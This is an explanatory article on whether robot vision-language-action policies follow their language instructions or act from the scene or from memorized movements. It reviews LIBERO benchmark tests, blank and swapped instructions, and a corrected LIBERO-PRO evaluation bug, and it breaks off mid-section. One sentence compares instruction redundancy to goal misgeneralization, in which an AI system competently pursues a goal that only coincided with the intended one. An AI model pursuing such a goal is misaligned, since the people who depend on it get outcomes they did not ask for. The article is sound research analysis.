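# Do language instructions set the goals of robot manipulation policies?

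## How a robot policy receives an instruction and can do without it

In language-conditioned robot manipulation, a person tells a robot arm what to do in ordinary words, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and a trained network, which roboticists call a policy, turns those words and a camera image into movement. According to *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, the main reason to want such a policy is that most people who will use robots cannot program them, but nearly everyone can state a goal in a sentence.

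The best policies now complete more than 95% of the tasks on the usual simulated benchmark. But in tests from 2024 to 2026, many of them still finished a task after the experimenters had deleted the instruction, did the usual task when instructed to do another, or reached for the wrong object. A policy can score so well without following its instructions because of how it learns and, even more, because of what its demonstrations contain.

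### Learning from demonstrations

A language-conditioned policy assigns probabilities to actions given an observation and an instruction, which roboticists write as π(a | o, l). The observation o consists of one or more camera images and the robot's joint angles and gripper opening. The instruction l is a sentence. The action a is typically a small displacement and rotation of the gripper, with a command to open or close it. The observation changes several times a second, while the instruction usually stays the same throughout an episode.

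An instruction is useful only when the image leaves some part of the task unspecified. *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks* (Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot in front of a bin, where the image doesn't show which object it should take out. Earlier systems specified the object with a hand-designed code, such as a vector with a one in the entry for the target object and zeros elsewhere. A sentence can also specify the object, and people already know how to write one.

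Most of these policies learn by behaviour cloning. A human operator steers the robot through a task, software records the images, joint positions and movements, and each recording carries a sentence describing the task. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the standard objective, which is to choose the θ that maximizes

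E[ log π_θ(a | o, l) ],

where the average E runs over all recorded combinations of action, observation and instruction. Other policies output the movement directly as numbers, and their loss can be as simple as the mean absolute difference between the predicted and the recorded movement. In both cases the loss compares movements with movements. It has no term for whether the network used the sentence, or used it correctly. For the training procedure the sentence is one more input that may help to predict the action, on a par with the colour of the tabletop.

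### From image and words to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a network already trained on images and text. *OpenVLA* (2024), an open model with 7 billion parameters, has the common layout. A vision encoder cuts the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small projector network maps these vectors into the input space of a language model, so that image patches and pieces of words form one sequence of tokens. The language model then outputs tokens that encode a movement. OpenVLA divides the range of each action dimension (three for position, three for rotation, one for the gripper) into 256 bins and represents them with the 256 least used tokens in the model's vocabulary. Like other language models, it is trained by next-token prediction, but only the action tokens count towards the loss.

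Producing one movement at a time in this way is slow, so newer policies output an action chunk, a short run of future movements. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduced OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA whose chunks are 8 steps long on the simulated benchmark. In π0, the predecessor of π0.5, chunks are 50 steps long, and a separate set of 300 million weights, the "action expert", generates them by flow matching (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*). During training, flow matching mixes recorded movements with random noise, and the network learns the direction from the noise towards the recorded movement. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and follows that direction in small steps, ten in π0, to reach a movement. Different starting noise can lead to different movements, so the policy can represent several ways of acting in the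 same situation.

The first of these models were small and purpose-built. Stepputtis and colleagues combined an object detector and word embeddings with a controller for a simulated seven-joint arm, which picked up cups and poured from them. The system succeeded in 84% of two-part tasks with computer-generated instructions and in 64% when people phrased the instructions freely. *CLIPort* (2021) used visual and language features from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to predict one pixel at which to pick and another at which to place. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name VLA for vision-language models trained further on a combination of web data and robot demonstrations, with up to 55 billion parameters. OpenVLA (2024) was a much smaller open alternative trained on 970,000 demonstrations. Later that year, Physical Intelligence presented π0, trained on more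 than 10,000 hours of robot data. In 2025 came OpenVLA-OFT and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which was also trained on web data and spoken guidance from human supervisors. Nvidia's recent GR00T N1.7 uses flow matching, as π0.5 does, and *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested the two side by side.

### The four LIBERO suites

Many of the controlled tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *LIBERO* (2023) to study lifelong learning, which is how a robot that learns one task after another carries its knowledge forward. They wanted suites of tasks that vary one kind of knowledge at a time, and they recorded 50 human demonstrations for every task. Researchers now mostly train on all the demonstrations at once and then test on the same tasks. Feng, Sun and colleagues followed a protocol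 in *DIVA* (2026) in which one policy attempts 40 tasks 50 times each, from starting positions supplied with the benchmark. OpenVLA-OFT averages a 97.1% success rate under much the same conditions.

Each of the four suites in common use has ten tasks.

In **Spatial**, every task is to put a bowl on a plate. The scene has two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies the right one by its location. The layout differs from task to task.

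In **Object**, every task is to move one item into a basket. The instructions, which *TGRPO* (2025) lists, differ only in the noun phrase that names the item, such as alphabet soup, cream cheese, ketchup or milk.

In **Goal**, all ten tasks have the same objects in the same positions, and only the request differs. For example, the robot may have to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove.

**Long** consists of tasks with several steps, such as turning on the stove and then putting a moka pot on it.

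In the Spatial and Object demonstrations, each layout comes with only one request, so anyone who has seen the training data can name the task from the picture, which is impossible in Goal. Someone who hadn't seen the data would need the instruction. In Spatial, they couldn't otherwise tell which of two identical bowls to move. Object scenes also allow several tasks: Chen and colleagues found 50 ordered pairs of Object tasks in which the scene of one task also contains the item that the other requests, an average of five alternative targets per scene.

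### Why the sentence can be redundant

Suppose the training data contain ten scenes, with 50 demonstrations of a single task in each. A policy that never reads the instruction and has learned only which movement goes with which scene outputs the recorded movement on every training example. Its training loss is therefore zero, setting aside small variations between human demonstrations, which the instruction would not help predict either. A policy that reads the instruction, finds the named object and moves it also has zero loss, so nothing in the data favors one policy over the other. AI safety researchers worry about a similar ambiguity called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training.

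Now put all ten tasks into one scene. At the start of an episode the image is identical whatever the request, so the sentence-blind policy attempts task 1 with some probability q₁, task 2 with probability q₂, and so on. If the test requests each task equally often and an episode completes at most one of them, its success rate is at most

(q₁ + q₂ + … + q₁₀) / 10 = 10%.

How the policy spreads its guesses makes no difference. A policy trained on absolute error may do even worse, because it minimizes its loss by predicting the median of the ten recorded movements, and that median may lead to a spot with nothing to grasp.

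Information theory expresses the same point through conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one thing after one has seen another. With one task per scene, H(task | scene) is 0 bits. With ten equally frequent tasks in one scene it is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, and the sentence has to supply them. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, turn this into a bound on how much the instruction and the action can have in common once the scene is known:

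I(l; a | o) = H(l | o) − H(l | a, o) ≤ H(l | o).

If the scene already determines the instruction, the right-hand side is near zero, and so is the left-hand side. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion: π(a | o, l) equals p(a | o) · p(l | a, o) / p(l | o), where p(a | o) describes which actions are usual in the scene. When the scene alone predicts the instruction, also knowing the action hardly changes the prediction, so the other two factors nearly cancel and leave p(a | o), a policy that doesn't depend on the instruction.

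Lian and colleagues also trained one VLA architecture on all four LIBERO suites with the instruction hidden throughout, and compared it with the ordinary version.

| Suite | What the demonstrations pair with each scene | Success without language | Success with language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | one task | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | one task | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | mostly one task | 86.0% | 92.0% |
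| Goal | ten tasks | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The 9.8% on Goal is almost exactly what guessing would give. The instruction may help on Long and Spatial, where the gaps are six to eight points, but a comparison of one architecture cannot settle whether the words themselves account for those gaps. On 24 household tasks from another simulated benchmark, RoboCasa, the same comparison gave 44.6% without language and 47.8% with it.

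The evidence is less clear when the training data are more varied. Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot demonstrations, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, and report an action loss of 0.13 without language and 0.08 with it. They call the two losses comparable, but the first is more than 50% higher. In simulated scenes that looked different from the training data, the policy trained without language almost never succeeded, while a baseline that used language and the same software framework succeeded 55.2% of the time. They interpret the failure as the result of a visual shortcut. It also suggests that the instructions in these collections were of some use to the policy.

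All these figures describe policies trained without language. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), a study of how VLAs respond to conflicting instructions, also trained its comparison models this way. It fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT with an empty instruction in an otherwise unchanged prompt, and removed the language tokens entirely for other models. Such models show how well the data lets a policy perform from the scene alone. Only changing the instruction at test time can show whether a policy trained with instructions depends on them.

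Lian and colleagues write that near-zero conditional entropy prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene supplies. That claim is stronger than the inequality supports. The bound concerns the training data, in which sentence and scene always agree, and doesn't determine what a network does when they disagree. A policy that relied entirely on the sentence would fit one-task-per-scene data perfectly well. Pretraining on text, the order in which features become easy to learn, and the details of the architecture could all affect whether a policy relies on the sentence or the scene.

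Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, give a different argument for redundancy. A recording with T frames supplies T images and T actions but only one sentence, and they expect this imbalance to push training towards visual cues. The imbalance alone cannot make the sentence redundant, since LIBERO-Goal has the same imbalance and no policy can succeed there without language. However, the ten Goal tasks look alike only in the opening images. Once the gripper is halfway to the stove, the image shows which task is under way, and a network can predict the next movement without the instruction. Kim and colleagues similarly observe that, for a real two-armed robot scooping ingredients into a bowl, the instruction may matter only at particular moments, such as just after the robot has grasped the spoon and has to turn to one ingredient or another. So even when a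 task requires the instruction, most of the training loss may come from frames where the policy doesn't need it.

Chen and colleagues note that the instruction alone also identifies the task in the LIBERO demonstrations, so H(task | instruction) is near zero as well. Goal requires a policy to tell ten sentences apart, but not to work out what they mean. Because the bowl is always in nearly the same place, a network could treat each sentence as a label for one familiar movement and use the camera to correct the last few centimetres. Liu and colleagues found an early hint of this in 2023, when policies given embeddings of the full task descriptions did no better than those given embeddings of bare task identifiers. A high score on Goal therefore rules out a policy that ignores its instructions, but does not show whether the words direct the arm to an object or merely select a movement.

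### What experimenters change

Normal test episodes pair instructions with scenes in the same way as the training data, so experimenters have to break those pairings. Suppose a policy has learned to respond to "put the bowl on the stove" in a scene that also contains a plate and a drawer. A blank instruction removes the sentence, and a nonsense instruction replaces it with meaningless text. A swapped instruction describes another task that is possible in the same scene, such as putting the bowl in the drawer. A paraphrase expresses the same request in different words. Experimenters can also keep the sentence and move the objects, for example by exchanging the bowl and the plate.

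Chen and colleagues sort such tests by whether the correct action changes. A nuisance change leaves the correct action the same, and paraphrases and new object colours are usually of this kind. A counterfactual change, such as swapping the instruction or the positions of two objects, makes a different action correct. Moving the target by ten centimetres is one borderline case, because the arm has to end up somewhere else but the familiar movement with a slight visual correction may still succeed. Chen and colleagues therefore recalculated one of their main results without such trials.

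This distinction affects how to interpret published robustness scores. LIBERO-Plus, a widely used extension of the LIBERO benchmark, contains 10,030 variants that alter the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the instruction's wording, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the object layout. The policy that Feng and colleagues trained scores 98.0% on LIBERO and 72.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Many of these variants do not change the required action, so a policy that only repeats familiar movements could earn much of the LIBERO-Plus score.

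Blank and nonsense instructions fit neither category, since no action is correct for them. Experimenters count how often the policy completes the scene's original task anyway. A high count is good evidence of a scene shortcut, in which the policy does whatever task the scene came with in training. A low count is harder to interpret because most policies were not trained on empty or garbled sentences, and the unfamiliar input may disrupt them. Swapping instructions and moving objects reveal more, because these tests can also expose an instruction shortcut, in which the policy uses the sentence to select a trained movement or place without checking where the named object now is. The alternative to both shortcuts is grounding, which means linking a word in the instruction to the right thing in the current image.

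Experimenters measure a policy's success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the requested task, and its grounding rate, the share in which the gripper touches the requested object. A trial in which the robot grasps the right bowl but drops it counts toward the grounding rate but not the success rate.

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from these tests. The first is that the policies ignore language and choose actions from the scene alone. The second is that the instruction does have an effect, but only selects a memorized movement, whether or not that movement suits the objects now on the table. The third is that policies use language only as far as their training data made it necessary for choosing the right action.

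## The view that these policies ignore language and act from the scene

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *LIBERO-Plus* that current models tend to "ignore language instructions completely". On their account, a VLA trained in the usual way becomes a vision-action model, whose actions depend only on the scene.

They came to this view after an unexpected result. For LIBERO-Plus they altered seven features of the LIBERO tasks, one at a time, and tested ten policies. To vary the language, they had a language model rewrite the instructions. Some rewrites added irrelevant chatter, and others replaced plain names with roundabout descriptions, so that the plate in "push the plate to the front of the stove" became a "flat surface used for holding food". The rewrites lowered success by 25 points on average, less than any other alteration except a new background, even though the policies had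 been trained on only a few dozen plain sentences. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points, compared with 37 when the camera moved and 60 when the arm started from a different pose.

Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the policies might understand language well enough to follow the rewritten instructions, they might pick out a few keywords, or they might complete the tasks from the camera image and rely little on the instruction. They thought the keyword explanation was unlikely, because OpenVLA-OFT still did well when roundabout descriptions replaced the keywords. Testing with an empty instruction can decide between the other two, since understanding language can't help a policy that is given no words.

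### Deleting or garbling the sentence

Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with an empty instruction as with the real one. *When Vision Overrides Language* gives exact figures for this policy and two others. The policies had gone through ordinary LIBERO training with instructions, and the experimenters removed the instruction only at test time.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
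|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | normal | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0 | normal | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| π0 | none | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | normal | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| π0.5 | none | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |

With no instruction to identify the item, OpenVLA-OFT lost 0.2 points on Object and put the right item in the basket in 98% of episodes. Its other scores without instructions are close to those of the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without language. The two architectures differ, so the match is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if OpenVLA-OFT had learned to do most of its tasks from the scene, even though every training example included a correct instruction.

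The experimenters also ran the reverse test, giving the policies an instruction but no camera image, and average success fell below 1% for all three. They take this as a sign that the policies rely mainly on vision. But a policy that followed instructions perfectly would also fail without a camera, because an instruction like "Put the bowl on the stove" doesn't specify where the bowl is.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with "xxx" or a random string of letters. The arm still made the same motions and delivered the dressing. They then kept the instruction and changed the scene. When alphabet soup stood where the dressing had been, the arm reached for the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the arm followed nearly the same path, so the gripper closed on empty air. They conclude that scores above 90%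 on LIBERO reflect rote recall. They present these cases as illustrated episodes, without success rates, so it is hard to tell how typical they are.

If the policy that grasped at empty air was acting from the scene, it must have been responding to something coarser than the target itself, such as the general arrangement of the table, because the target was missing. Its movement must also have depended largely on where the target used to be. Fei and colleagues found a similar dependence on position. Several of their policies performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse once the target had moved.

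### Asking for another task in the same scene

Doing the usual task is a sensible guess when the instruction is blank, but not when the instruction asks for a different task. Fei and colleagues tested the second case on Object scenes by changing the target in both the instruction and the success criterion, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success dropped nearly to zero. In all five episodes they illustrate, the arm moved the item paired with that scene in training, such as the soup when the instruction asked for butter.

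*When Vision Overrides Language* does this on a larger scale with a benchmark, LIBERO-CF. Each of its 50 tasks uses a familiar LIBERO layout and gives an instruction that is feasible there but was never paired with that layout in the demonstrations. The instructions ask for an object that had only been part of the background, a different grocery item, a new sequence of steps, or an object absent from the LIBERO training data. Each policy attempted every task 50 times, and the experimenters counted how often it followed the instruction and how often it did the old task instead.

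| Policy | Touched the requested object | Touched the old task's object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT appears to have almost entirely ignored the instruction. It completed the old task nearly 200 times as often as the requested one.

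Lack of practice with the requested movement in that scene doesn't explain the low success on new tasks, because a clumsy policy would drop or miss the requested object rather than competently deliver another one. *Ground, Guide, Act* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that π0.5 can usually grasp the requested object once the gripper is above it. A conventional controller steered the open gripper to a point above the object and then handed control back to π0.5. On LIBERO-PRO tasks with a changed target, this raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 lifted the requested object from 40.0% to 91.5%.

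Zheng and colleagues also started a policy twice from the same scene, once with an instruction naming a new target and once with an empty string, and recorded which object it lifted first. If the instruction matters, the two runs should differ. On Object scenes, OpenVLA-OFT lifted the same object first in 96.0% of the pairs. Given the new instruction, it lifted the old target in 94.0% of 50 episodes and the new one in none. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT lifted the old target in 90.0% of episodes, and OpenWAM, a recent policy that joins action prediction to a learned model of the world, lifted it in 92.0%.

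This is the cleanest design of the group because it directly measures whether the instruction changes the choice of object. The results for the other two policies are harder to compare. The 90.0% agreement that Zheng and colleagues highlight for π0.5 comes from Long, and the 86.0% for π0 comes from a simulated two-armed robot that hands a cube from one gripper to the other. The instruction was even less useful for adapting a policy to that one task than for training one on LIBERO.

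### Why the scene might win

*When Vision Overrides Language* starts its explanation with the small number of tasks demonstrated in each scene. Fine-tuning ties the movements for those tasks strongly to the image and the movements for other tasks only weakly, even if the policy met similar tasks in its broader earlier training. The architecture may also contribute, since an image enters the network as hundreds or thousands of tokens and the instruction as a few dozen. The token count alone is a poor argument, though, because a transformer can give one important word more weight than a thousand image patches.

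The study expresses the idea with the same use of Bayes' rule as Lian and colleagues:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

According to this argument, training on narrow data makes the first factor, the usual actions in the scene, so dominant that P(a | o, l) ≈ P(a | o), and the policy ends up acting from the image alone.

The formula is sound, but it doesn't imply the collapse, which is a claim about trained networks that only tests can support. It also helps to separate two things that the word "collapse" runs together. Let A be the movement towards the old object and B the movement towards the requested one. Dividing the formula for B by the formula for A gives

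P(B | o, l) / P(A | o, l) = [P(B | o) / P(A | o)] · [P(l | B, o) / P(l | A, o)].

In a true collapse the last ratio is 1, and the instruction makes no difference to the choice. But the arm can go to the wrong object most of the time even when the instruction does affect the choice. Suppose the policy would choose the old object, A, 99% of the time and B 1% of the time without an instruction, and that the instruction multiplies the odds of B by 20. The odds of B are then 20 to 99, so the arm still goes to A in about 83% of episodes. An observer who counted only failures would say that the policy ignores language, although the instruction has raised the probability of the right choice from 1% to 17%.

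The study's grasp maps suggest that π0.5 is in this second situation. The maps show where the gripper closed in 50 trials under each of three conditions. With the training instruction, the grasps formed a tight cluster on the old object. With no instruction, most still landed there. With a new instruction, they spread over both the old object and the requested one. The old object clearly influenced the grasps, but the words clearly did too, because the new instruction produced a different map from the empty one.

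In another experiment, the researchers removed the old object from the scene and repeated the new instructions. Averaged over the three policies, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and the success rate from 20.0% to 40.0%.

| Policy | Grounding rate, old object present | Grounding rate, old object removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% |

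The researchers conclude that the old object acts as a strong visual attractor. That seems right, though some of the gain could be an artefact, because a policy that ignored the instruction would also touch the requested object by accident more often with one object fewer on the table. Running the policy with blank instructions in the same scenes would show how often. But such accidents probably don't explain π0's 92.7%. If the instruction had no influence, removing the old object should mostly have produced the grasps at empty air that Zhou and colleagues illustrate. Instead, the gripper usually found the object named in the instruction. The experiment is therefore evidence that the scene strongly influences the policy, as this view holds, but also that the policy does not ignore language.

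### The loading error in LIBERO-PRO

Some of the most dramatic results supporting this view came from LIBERO-PRO, in which Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on variants of the LIBERO tasks. The Semantic variants paraphrased the instruction, while the Task variants changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from picking up the bottle to picking up the bowl. The three policies scored 82% to 98% on the four Semantic suites and 0% or 1% on the four Task suites. Together, these results seemed conclusive, because the policies apparently did the same thing however the instruction was worded and kept doing it when the instruction and goal changed.

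The released evaluation code never gave the policies the altered instructions. Chen and colleagues explain that each LIBERO-PRO task has a description file, which contains the altered instruction and the condition the simulator checks for success. The simulator read the success condition from inside the file, as intended, but the evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which still spelled out the original request. In a Task variant, the policy was therefore told to move the bottle and marked as failing for not moving the bowl. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the problem.

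Under this code, even a perfectly obedient policy would have scored near zero on the Task variants, so the published zeros are not evidence that the policies disregard instructions. The Semantic variants effectively repeated the original test, which is why their scores are so close to the original ones and can't be used to judge how the policies handle paraphrases.

Chen and colleagues corrected the code to read the instruction from inside the file, then tested the official π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 policies with 500 episodes per suite.

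| Task variants | π0.5 as first published | π0.5 after the correction | GR00T N1.7 after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1% | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| Object | 1% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Goal | 0% | 21.2% | 10.0% |
| Long | 1% | 17.0% | 10.2% |

The corrected average for π0.5 is 25.6%, close to the 25.1% that Zheng and colleagues report for the same policy on Task variants, so the result looks reliable. Its corrected Semantic scores stayed high, between 90.8% and 99.0%, and this time the policy did receive paraphrases.

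The faulty code accidentally created a control condition. π0.5 completed about 1% of the changed tasks when given the original sentence and about a quarter when given the changed one. The figures come from different research groups, whose set-ups may have varied in other details, but the main difference is the sentence. A policy that ignored language completely would have scored the same both times.

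A quarter is still a poor result, and the tasks themselves don't explain it. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that reads the target's name from the delivered instruction, gets the object's true position from the simulator and carries out a standard pick-and-place movement. On the Object Task variants, it succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes, compared with 11.0% for π0.5. This shows that the new instruction is now delivered and that nearly all the requested tasks are feasible. The program doesn't have to find anything in an image, so its success rate isn't a standard for how well a policy should do.

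The error doesn't affect other parts of LIBERO-PRO. Moving the objects doesn't require a new instruction, and in those variants OpenVLA and π0 averaged 0% on every suite, while π0.5 ranged from 8% on Long to 38% on Goal. Chen and colleagues found a similar range, 9.4% to 46.6%, when they repeated the test with π0.5. The illustrated episodes with the replaced and the missing salad dressing also kept the original instruction, but they suggest a policy that is inattentive to objects rather than to words.

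The evidence from nonsense strings is doubtful because Zhou and colleagues don't describe how they passed "xxx" to the policy. If the string went through the same description files, the policy may have received the ordinary request for salad dressing, which would explain why the arm fetched it. The blank-instruction results for OpenVLA-OFT make the reported behaviour believable on Object scenes, but they come from separate experiments, and a different policy might have reacted differently. For example, π0 completed only 26.8% of the Object tasks without an instruction.

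### Whether the policies ignore the sentence completely

The strongest wording of the view also conflicts with Fei and colleagues' own data. If a policy ignored the instruction, rewriting it would change the success rate only by chance. Yet under their rewrites, success rates fell from 76.5% to 26.8% for OpenVLA, from 79.1% to 44.2% for WorldVLA, another of the ten policies, and from 94.2% to 61.0% for π0. Fei and colleagues call the impact of language minor because the average drop of 25 points was the second smallest among the seven types of alteration. But the other alterations, such as large camera movements, were severe, so a change could do less damage than they did and still be harmful. Their argument fits OpenVLA-OFT, on which they ran most of their follow-up tests, much better than it fits the ten policies as a group.

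Even OpenVLA-OFT is insensitive to language only on some tasks. On LIBERO-Plus with rewritten instructions, its success rate was still 99.0% on the Object suite but dropped to 53.2% on the Goal suite. This difference fits the view that policies learn to use language where the training data require it.

A drop in performance when instructions are reworded does not prove that a policy understands them. An unfamiliar sentence might disturb the network's output without any word having its proper effect. In one failure collected by Fei and colleagues, the rewritten instruction asked for a "dark-colored dish", meaning a black bowl, and the arm went to the cookies. The words evidently changed the robot's behavior, but it is unclear whether the policy was searching for anything dark or dish-like.

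The same ambiguity affects the blank-instruction scores. π0's average fell from 94.2% to 18.5%, which contradicts the statement in *When Vision Overrides Language* that all three policies keep high performance on vision alone. π0 may depend on the sentence, or the unfamiliar empty string may merely disrupt it. The swapped instructions help to distinguish these explanations. On the LIBERO-CF tasks that ask for a former background object, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of episodes and the old one in 37.1% (in some episodes it touched both), so the sentence clearly redirected the arm. On the tasks that ask for a different grocery item, the figures were 6.0% and 59.4%, so there the same network, with the same weights, acted mostly from the scene.

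Fei and colleagues' report that a blank instruction caused significant degradation only on Long also can't be right as it stands, because a policy without an instruction can only guess among Goal's ten tasks. In the blank-instruction table above, OpenVLA-OFT scores 10.0% on Goal and π0.5 scores 10.2%. Fei and colleagues reason that tasks with many steps, like those in Long, force a policy to attend to language. They used a separate set of weights for each suite, whereas the other study used one set for all four, but no set of weights could supply the missing information. Either the statement is a slip or the policy still received some information about which task to do.

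The later study also weakens their explanation. Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT scored 9.5 points lower on Long, 14.4 lower on Spatial and 87.9 lower on Goal. Long, the suite with the longest tasks, was among the least affected, so the number of steps seems to matter far less than whether the policy can infer the task from the scene.

The view is therefore more accurate for some policies and tasks than for others. It is almost literally true of OpenVLA-OFT on Object scenes, where two independent groups have found that blanking the instruction barely affects performance and changing the request barely changes what the policy does. For π0.5 it is an exaggeration. In 200 episodes across the four Task suites, Zheng and colleagues saw π0.5 lift the newly requested object 33.0% of the time and the original one 40.0%, so both the scene and the instruction influence it.

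The LIBERO-CF paper reaches much the same assessment by comparing policies, and describes the failures as a spectrum that depends on architecture and training. It also introduces a run-time correction, Counterfactual Action Guidance, which amplifies the difference the instruction makes to a policy's output, so it cannot work on a policy whose output the instruction does not change. The correction helped π0.5 considerably more than OpenVLA-OFT.

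The widest contrast on LIBERO-CF comes from X-VLA, a smaller policy with 0.9 billion parameters. On the multi-step tasks, it touched the requested object in 98.2% of episodes, compared with 51.6% for π0.5, 20.4% for π0 and 4.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. When the request was for a different grocery item, X-VLA touched the requested item in 1.4% of episodes.

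## The view that the instruction retrieves a memorized movement

A policy can respond to a changed instruction and still do the wrong thing. When Chen and colleagues told π0.5 to put a plate on the cabinet, a request that was not in its training data, the arm neatly put the bowl there, as in the demonstrations. On their account, the instruction selects a trained movement, and the policy uses the camera to carry it out but never checks whether that movement suits the current request and scene. They call this instruction-action binding.

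### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

Chen and colleagues compare two idealized policies. A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to, r(l), finds that thing in the current observation, and acts on the result:

π_ground(a | o, l) = π(a | g(o, r(l))).

A lookup policy compares the instruction with the trained instructions l₁, l₂, … and performs the movement that came with the closest one:

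π_lookup(a | o, l) = π(a | k(l)), where k(l) = argmin_j d(f(l), f(l_j)).

Here f turns a sentence into a vector, d measures the distance between two vectors, and k(l) is the index of the nearest training instruction. If the sentence about the plate is closest to the training sentence about the bowl, this policy moves the bowl.

Both policies can fit the same demonstrations. In flow matching, the mixture of a recorded movement a and random noise a₀ is

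a_t = (1 − t) a₀ + t a,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the squared error in the direction a − a₀ that the network v_θ predicts,

E[ ‖v_θ(a_t, t | o, l) − (a − a₀)‖² ].

The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional average, so the best possible network outputs

v*(a_t, t | o, l) = E[ a − a₀ | a_t, t, o, l ].

Rearranging the mixing formula gives a − a₀ = (a − a_t) / (1 − t). The network already receives a_t and t, so all it has left to predict is a, the recorded movement. If the nearest trained instruction almost determines that movement, the average hardly changes when k(l) replaces the observation and the instruction:

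E[ a − a₀ | a_t, t, o, l ] ≈ E[ a − a₀ | a_t, t, k(l) ].

A lookup policy therefore reaches nearly the same loss as a grounded one. The small difference comes from details that camera images help the policy account for, such as objects starting a centimetre or two apart in different demonstrations. So training favours a lookup policy that makes small visual corrections over one that replays a fixed path. But a grounded policy makes the same corrections, so the loss still doesn't distinguish it from a lookup policy that makes them.

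Any loss that compares predicted with recorded movements leaves the same gap as flow matching. Like the parallel argument about scenes, the derivation shows what the data permit, not what a network will learn. But it implies that more demonstrations of the same kind shouldn't help. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations, and each time its success on swapped positions and changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below that on the original tasks. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, derive much the same result from information theory. If a noun always comes with one verb in the training data, the verb adds no information about the action once the noun is known. They expect this to cause "noun lock-in", where a policy that has only ever picked up the bowl may grasp it when asked to push it.

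### Scores when the required action changes

A lookup policy should succeed under nuisance changes and fail under counterfactual ones. Swapping two objects doesn't change the instruction, and hence k(l), so the policy selects the same movement, which now leads to the wrong object. Chen and colleagues corrected LIBERO-PRO's instruction-loading error and then tested the official policies on it, with 500 episodes for each score.

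| Policy | Suite | Original | Paraphrase | New object appearance | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% |
| π0.5 | Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% |
| π0.5 | Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Spatial | 93.6% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 1.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Object | 95.6% | 97.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
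| GR00T N1.7 | Goal | 94.2% | 93.8% | 76.0% | 2.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Long | 89.0% | 88.4% | 54.6% | 0.2% |

In every suite, both policies did better under either nuisance change than under swapped positions or a changed task. The π0.5 figures replicate well. Across 8,000 episodes, Zheng and colleagues found that π0.5 scored 92.0% with paraphrases, 80.2% with new appearances and 22.2% with swapped positions. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports swap scores within two points of those above on Spatial, Object and Goal.

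In this table, GR00T N1.7 looks almost like a pure lookup. π0.5 doesn't, because it completes nearly half of the swapped Spatial tasks, which a pure lookup could not do. But a policy using a scene shortcut would also succeed on paraphrased instructions and fail when the target moves, so telling the two explanations apart requires looking at what the arm does when it fails.

### What the arm did in 381 trials

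Chen and colleagues built their own perturbations and recorded 381 trials of π0.5. On Goal they changed the verb, the object, the destination, or several of these. On Long they changed an object or the destination, or used a different task's instruction. On Spatial they changed the object, the phrase locating the bowl, or the destination. On Object they kept the instruction and changed the scene by swapping the target with another item, shifting it 10 cm, or both.

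An annotator compared each trial with the original task, the task now required and the other trained tasks, then gave it one of seven labels, which fall into five groups.

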